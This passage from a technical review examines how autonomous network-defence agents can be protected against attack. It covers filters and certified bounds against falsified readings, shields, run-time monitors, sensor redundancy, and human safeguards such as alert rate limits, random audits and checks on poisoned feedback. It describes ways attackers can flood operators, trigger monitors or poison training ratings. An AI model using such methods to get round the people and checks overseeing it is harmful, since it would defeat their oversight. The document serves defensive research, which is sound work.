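An ensemble of filters can also clean up false readings. Mohan and colleagues passed a driving agent's observations through three filters and averaged the results. One filter added random noise, while the other two rebuilt each observation from patterns found in normal driving. Under attack, each filter alone raised the agent's reward from 5.9 to about 7. All three together raised it to 18.4, compared with 30.6 without an attack, and cut the collision rate from 0.50 to 0.09.

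However, the attacker didn't know about the filters and calculated each false reading to fool the unprotected policy. An attacker who took the filters into account might do much more damage. Averaging is also less natural for network data, where many readings are yes or no.

### Certified bounds on input changes

A certificate is a proof that the agent will choose the same action however an attacker changes its inputs, within a stated limit. The earlier policy preferred "remove" to "monitor" by a margin of 0.4, based on 100 inputs with an average weight of 0.1. If an attacker can move every input by up to ε, the margin changes by at most 100 × 0.1 × ε = 10ε, so the choice cannot change if ε is below 0.04.

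For yes-or-no readings, a more useful limit is how many the attacker can falsify. If the two largest weights are 0.25 and 0.20, one false reading can change the margin by at most 0.25, which is too little to reverse the choice. Two can change it by up to 0.45, which may reverse the choice, so the certificate covers any single false reading but not every pair.

Deep networks are harder to certify because the proof has to follow possible changes through every layer. Simple methods overestimate these changes, so they may fail to certify a safe decision.

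A certificate also doesn't show that the action is good. The hand-written attacker Wrecker defeated KEEP without falsifying any readings, so certifying KEEP's choices wouldn't have helped.

### Limits on permitted actions

An *action mask* removes some actions from the agent's list before it chooses. A *shield* checks each proposed action and blocks or changes an unsafe one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises training the agent on the action the shield allowed, because otherwise the agent would link the outcome to an action that never happened.

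*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that calculates the risk of every action in every situation and blocks actions whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold. In one test, the agent had to reach a goal while an adversary chased it. The shield calculated risk as if the adversary would make the most harmful move possible, which left the agent free to focus on the goal. The test used a small grid that the software could model completely. A company network has far too many states for this, and many of them are hidden.

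CAGE 4 offers some evidence about a modest limit, a check that stops both KEEP and H-MARL Expert from giving orders to an agent that is still busy. When Rice and colleagues switched it off, KEEP lost another 100 points per episode and H-MARL Expert another 146, almost entirely in penalties for restores that never took place. They also trained KEEP from scratch four times with the check and four times without. The versions without it were ahead after 100 updates, but those with it were ahead from 200 updates on in all four pairs.

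This check prevents useless orders rather than dangerous ones. *Applying Action Masking and Curriculum Learning Techniques to Improve Data Efficiency* (2024) applied a similar check in a simulated industrial network. Masking invalid actions raised the agent's average return, but the paper leaves safety-based limits to future work.

Safety limits that are too rigid can help an attacker. KEEP orders about 77 restores per episode against the standard CAGE 4 attacker. A budget of 50, the figure in one of the safety contracts described earlier, would run out even if nobody tried to exhaust it. An attacker could use up the budget with false alarms and then begin the real attack. It would be safer to reserve part of the budget for critical machines and let an operator extend the budget when needed. A complete ban on isolating a server can also help an intruder by providing a good place to hide.

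### Run-time checks with a fallback

A run-time monitor looks for out-of-distribution situations, meaning those unlike the situations in the agent's training. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2024) adds such a monitor to a defender that combines hand-written decision rules with learned parts, and reports that detecting and responding to unfamiliar situations improved the agent's overall performance. A Vanderbilt University project report on SoS-VO, a website for security researchers, describes using a similar monitor to reveal differences between CybORG and an emulated version of CAGE 2. Finding such differences would be useful before moving an agent out of the simulator.

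The monitor needs a safe fallback. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a controller by Musau and colleagues that predicts which states a machine could soon reach. If any are unsafe, a simpler safety controller takes over. A robot can often stop, but a network defender that stops leaves the intruder free to continue. The defender might instead follow a playbook in urgent cases and ask a human for help with the rest.

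If the monitor raises false alarms on even 1% of steps, it will interrupt a 500-step episode five times on average. Attackers could trigger it deliberately, either to bring in a weaker fallback or to overload the operator. It may also miss an attacker like Wrecker, which combines only familiar actions but in a more damaging way.

### Independent sensors

Falsifying readings is harder when the defender compares sources that the intruder can't alter together. Suppose an intruder can hide from a machine's own log 90% of the time and from a separate network sensor 20% of the time. If these are independent, the intruder hides from both 18% of the time. But if both sources report through one server, an intruder who controls that server can hide from both.

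The defender must also decide how to respond when the sensors disagree. Treating an alarm from either sensor as real catches more attacks but brings in the false alarms from both. Hicks and colleagues warn that irrelevant inputs can give attackers more to manipulate, so a new sensor should add information the defender needs. They also describe FARLAND, a training environment whose attackers manipulate the defender's observations. Training in such an environment could teach a defender not to rely too heavily on one source.

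### Protecting human attention and feedback

The protections for people are mostly proposals. The closest tests used simulated analysts, different tasks or very small groups.

**Rate limits** are a defence against floods of alerts. In the earlier example, an attacker added 500 feints to a normal load of 150 cases, and the team could review 200. Suppose the software shows at most ten alerts a day from one machine and groups the rest. An attacker who controls five machines can then add only 50 cases, so the team can still review them all. An attacker who controls fifty machines can still get all 500 feints through. The grouped alerts must remain available, since one of them may be the real attack. Huang and Zhu's simulations of hiding alerts are the closest test of this idea.

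In **random audits**, people check a random sample of the alerts that the agent closed, looking for attacks it missed. If they check 2% of closed alerts and an attack accounts for ten of the closed alerts, the chance of checking at least one of those ten is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%. If the attacker repeats the attack every day for a month, the chance rises above 99%. Audits are therefore better at exposing a repeated attack than at stopping a single intrusion. Tong and colleagues' results support choosing the cases unpredictably, although their simulation didn't test audits of an agent's decisions.

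**Second reviewers** help most with actions that are hard to undo. If one reviewer approves 90% of justified isolations and 20% of unjustified ones, requiring two such reviewers to agree independently cuts unjustified approvals to 4%, but also cuts justified ones to 81%. The second review also takes time, and it adds little if both people read the same misleading summary.

**Feedback checks** defend against poisoning. A team could hold new ratings for a few days before training on them, keep a tamper-evident copy, and test each retrained agent on fixed cases with known answers. It should also check each type of case separately for sudden changes. In the earlier poisoning example, the attacker reversed half of the comparisons about one database server, but these were only 0.05% of all comparisons, so a check on the overall average would miss the change. These checks also make the agent learn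 more slowly from honest corrections.

**Practice drills** can show whether operators will overrule the agent. Organisers might plant 20 wrong recommendations in normal work, and analysts might catch 12, or 60%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, so the team would have to repeat the drill. Drills can also reveal practical faults. Against Wrecker, Rice and colleagues' scripted supervisor gained 173 points per episode with KEEP and 316 with H-MARL Expert by holding its orders until the agents were free. A human operator would need software that holds orders automatically, or at least shows when one has failed.

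### Common faults in published experiments

A good result means little if the experiment is faulty. McFadden and colleagues reviewed 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 for such faults. They chose the papers from 1,603 based on relevance and on citations or publication venue. Two reviewers judged each paper and agreed on 81.5% of their initial judgements. They gave the paper the benefit of the doubt when the evidence was unclear.

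Every paper had at least two of the 11 faults, fully or partly. The table shows some of the most relevant.

| Fault | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| No clear evidence that training had finished improving the policy | 71.2% |
| Too little analysis of variation between training runs | 66.7% |
| Hidden information not properly handled | 60.6% |
| Changing conditions, such as a new attacker strategy, not properly handled | 54.5% |
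| An oversimplified environment | 40.9% |

Only seven of the papers were about autonomous network defence, and the review excluded systems with several learning agents, such as the CAGE 4 teams. The percentages therefore describe RL in security generally.

The review also demonstrated the effects of some faults. In MiniCAGE, a defender trained to move before the attacker scored −17.2 in that order and −72.7 when the attacker moved first. In a test of software agents that search websites for vulnerabilities, the agents found 88.5% of them on unprotected pages but only 41.1% on pages that filtered their input. Giving an agent more distinct information raised its success rate from 75.2% to 85.3%, but this result was less conclusive because the confidence intervals overlapped considerably.

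### Building better training environments

Hicks and colleagues' guidance came from a November 2025 workshop with 25 experts from universities, companies and government. It distinguishes two ways a simulator can be misleading. The simulated network, users or attackers may be unrealistic, or they may be realistic but the agent may get the wrong observations, actions, timing or rewards.

To deal with the first problem, they recommend attackers that change strategy and, where possible, learn alongside the defender. Simulated employees should create realistic traffic and unusual but harmless activity, or the agent may learn to block normal work. Developers should compare a simple simulator with real software before making the simulator more detailed.

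The agent's observations should come from tools that a defender could really use, not from facts available only inside the simulator, which the guidance calls "magic" observations. Actions should take realistic amounts of time, and attackers, users and defenders should be able to act at the same time instead of taking turns. Rewards should reflect the defender's purpose, and researchers should also measure what happens to the network itself.

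The guidance is expert opinion backed by selected studies, and nobody has shown that following all of it produces a better defender. It also mostly covers environments with one defending agent and contains little about operators.

### Testing the whole team

A test of a human-agent team needs an attacker that adapts to both the person and the agent. This is difficult because learning attackers need a lot of practice. Trident trained on about 2,400 attacks per CAGE 4 defender, which would take 4,800 hours if each were a two-hour session with people. Researchers could instead train attackers against the agent and a simulated operator, then try the most damaging ones on real teams. Human attackers should also be able to change tactics between sessions, since the simulated operator will lack some human weaknesses. The attacks should include floods of alerts, misleading summaries and corrupted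 feedback.

The operators should be working analysts on shifts of normal length, handling mostly harmless alerts alongside other duties. They should use the agent for several weeks before the test, because trust takes time to develop. Researchers would then randomly assign comparable sessions to analysts alone, the agent alone or both together.

The score should combine damage from the attack, work lost through wrongful actions and the analysts' time. Suppose the three arrangements have these costs against three attackers:

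| | Attacker A | Attacker B | Attacker C | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst alone | 30 | 35 | 40 | 35 | 40 |
| Agent alone | 10 | 15 | 90 | 38 | 90 |
| Team | 20 | 25 | 45 | 30 | 45 |

The team has the lowest average cost, so it achieves complementarity by that measure, but the analyst alone has the lowest worst-case cost. An organisation that can't accept a cost above 40 would choose the analyst. It could make that choice only if the researchers published both the average and the worst-case costs.

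Published results also need enough detail to be compared. Rice and colleagues examined five tables that rank CAGE 4 defenders or attackers, and none gave full details of all four things needed: the trained model, how it sampled actions, the scoring criterion and the attacker. The scores of two identical copies of KEEP could differ by up to 14.9 points on the same 100 episodes, more than the 4.65 points between first and second place on the leaderboard.

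Existing studies each meet part of this standard.

| Study | Adaptive attacker | Real operators | Realistic workload | Person, agent and team compared | Worst case | Cost of disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of 37 virtual machines (Nyberg and colleagues) | No | Five people | Partly | Person and agent only | Results for two attackers | Yes |
| NATO exercise | Yes, rival teams | Yes | Yes, for an exercise | People with and without the agent | No | Partly, through uptime |
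| Six-node game | Yes | Online workers | No | Person and a barely trained agent | No | No |
| ContextBuddy | No | Mostly novices | No | All three | No | No |
| Policy shaping (Mujtaba and colleagues) | No | No | No | Agent only | Results for several attackers | Partly |
| Trident | Yes | No | No | Agent only | Yes, within its limits | Partly |
| Alert prioritisation (Tong and colleagues) | Yes | No | No | Software only | Yes, within its model | No |

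The studies with the most thorough attackers include no human operators. Researchers who add human-agent teams to Nyberg and colleagues' network, as suggested earlier, should therefore also add an attacker that learns.
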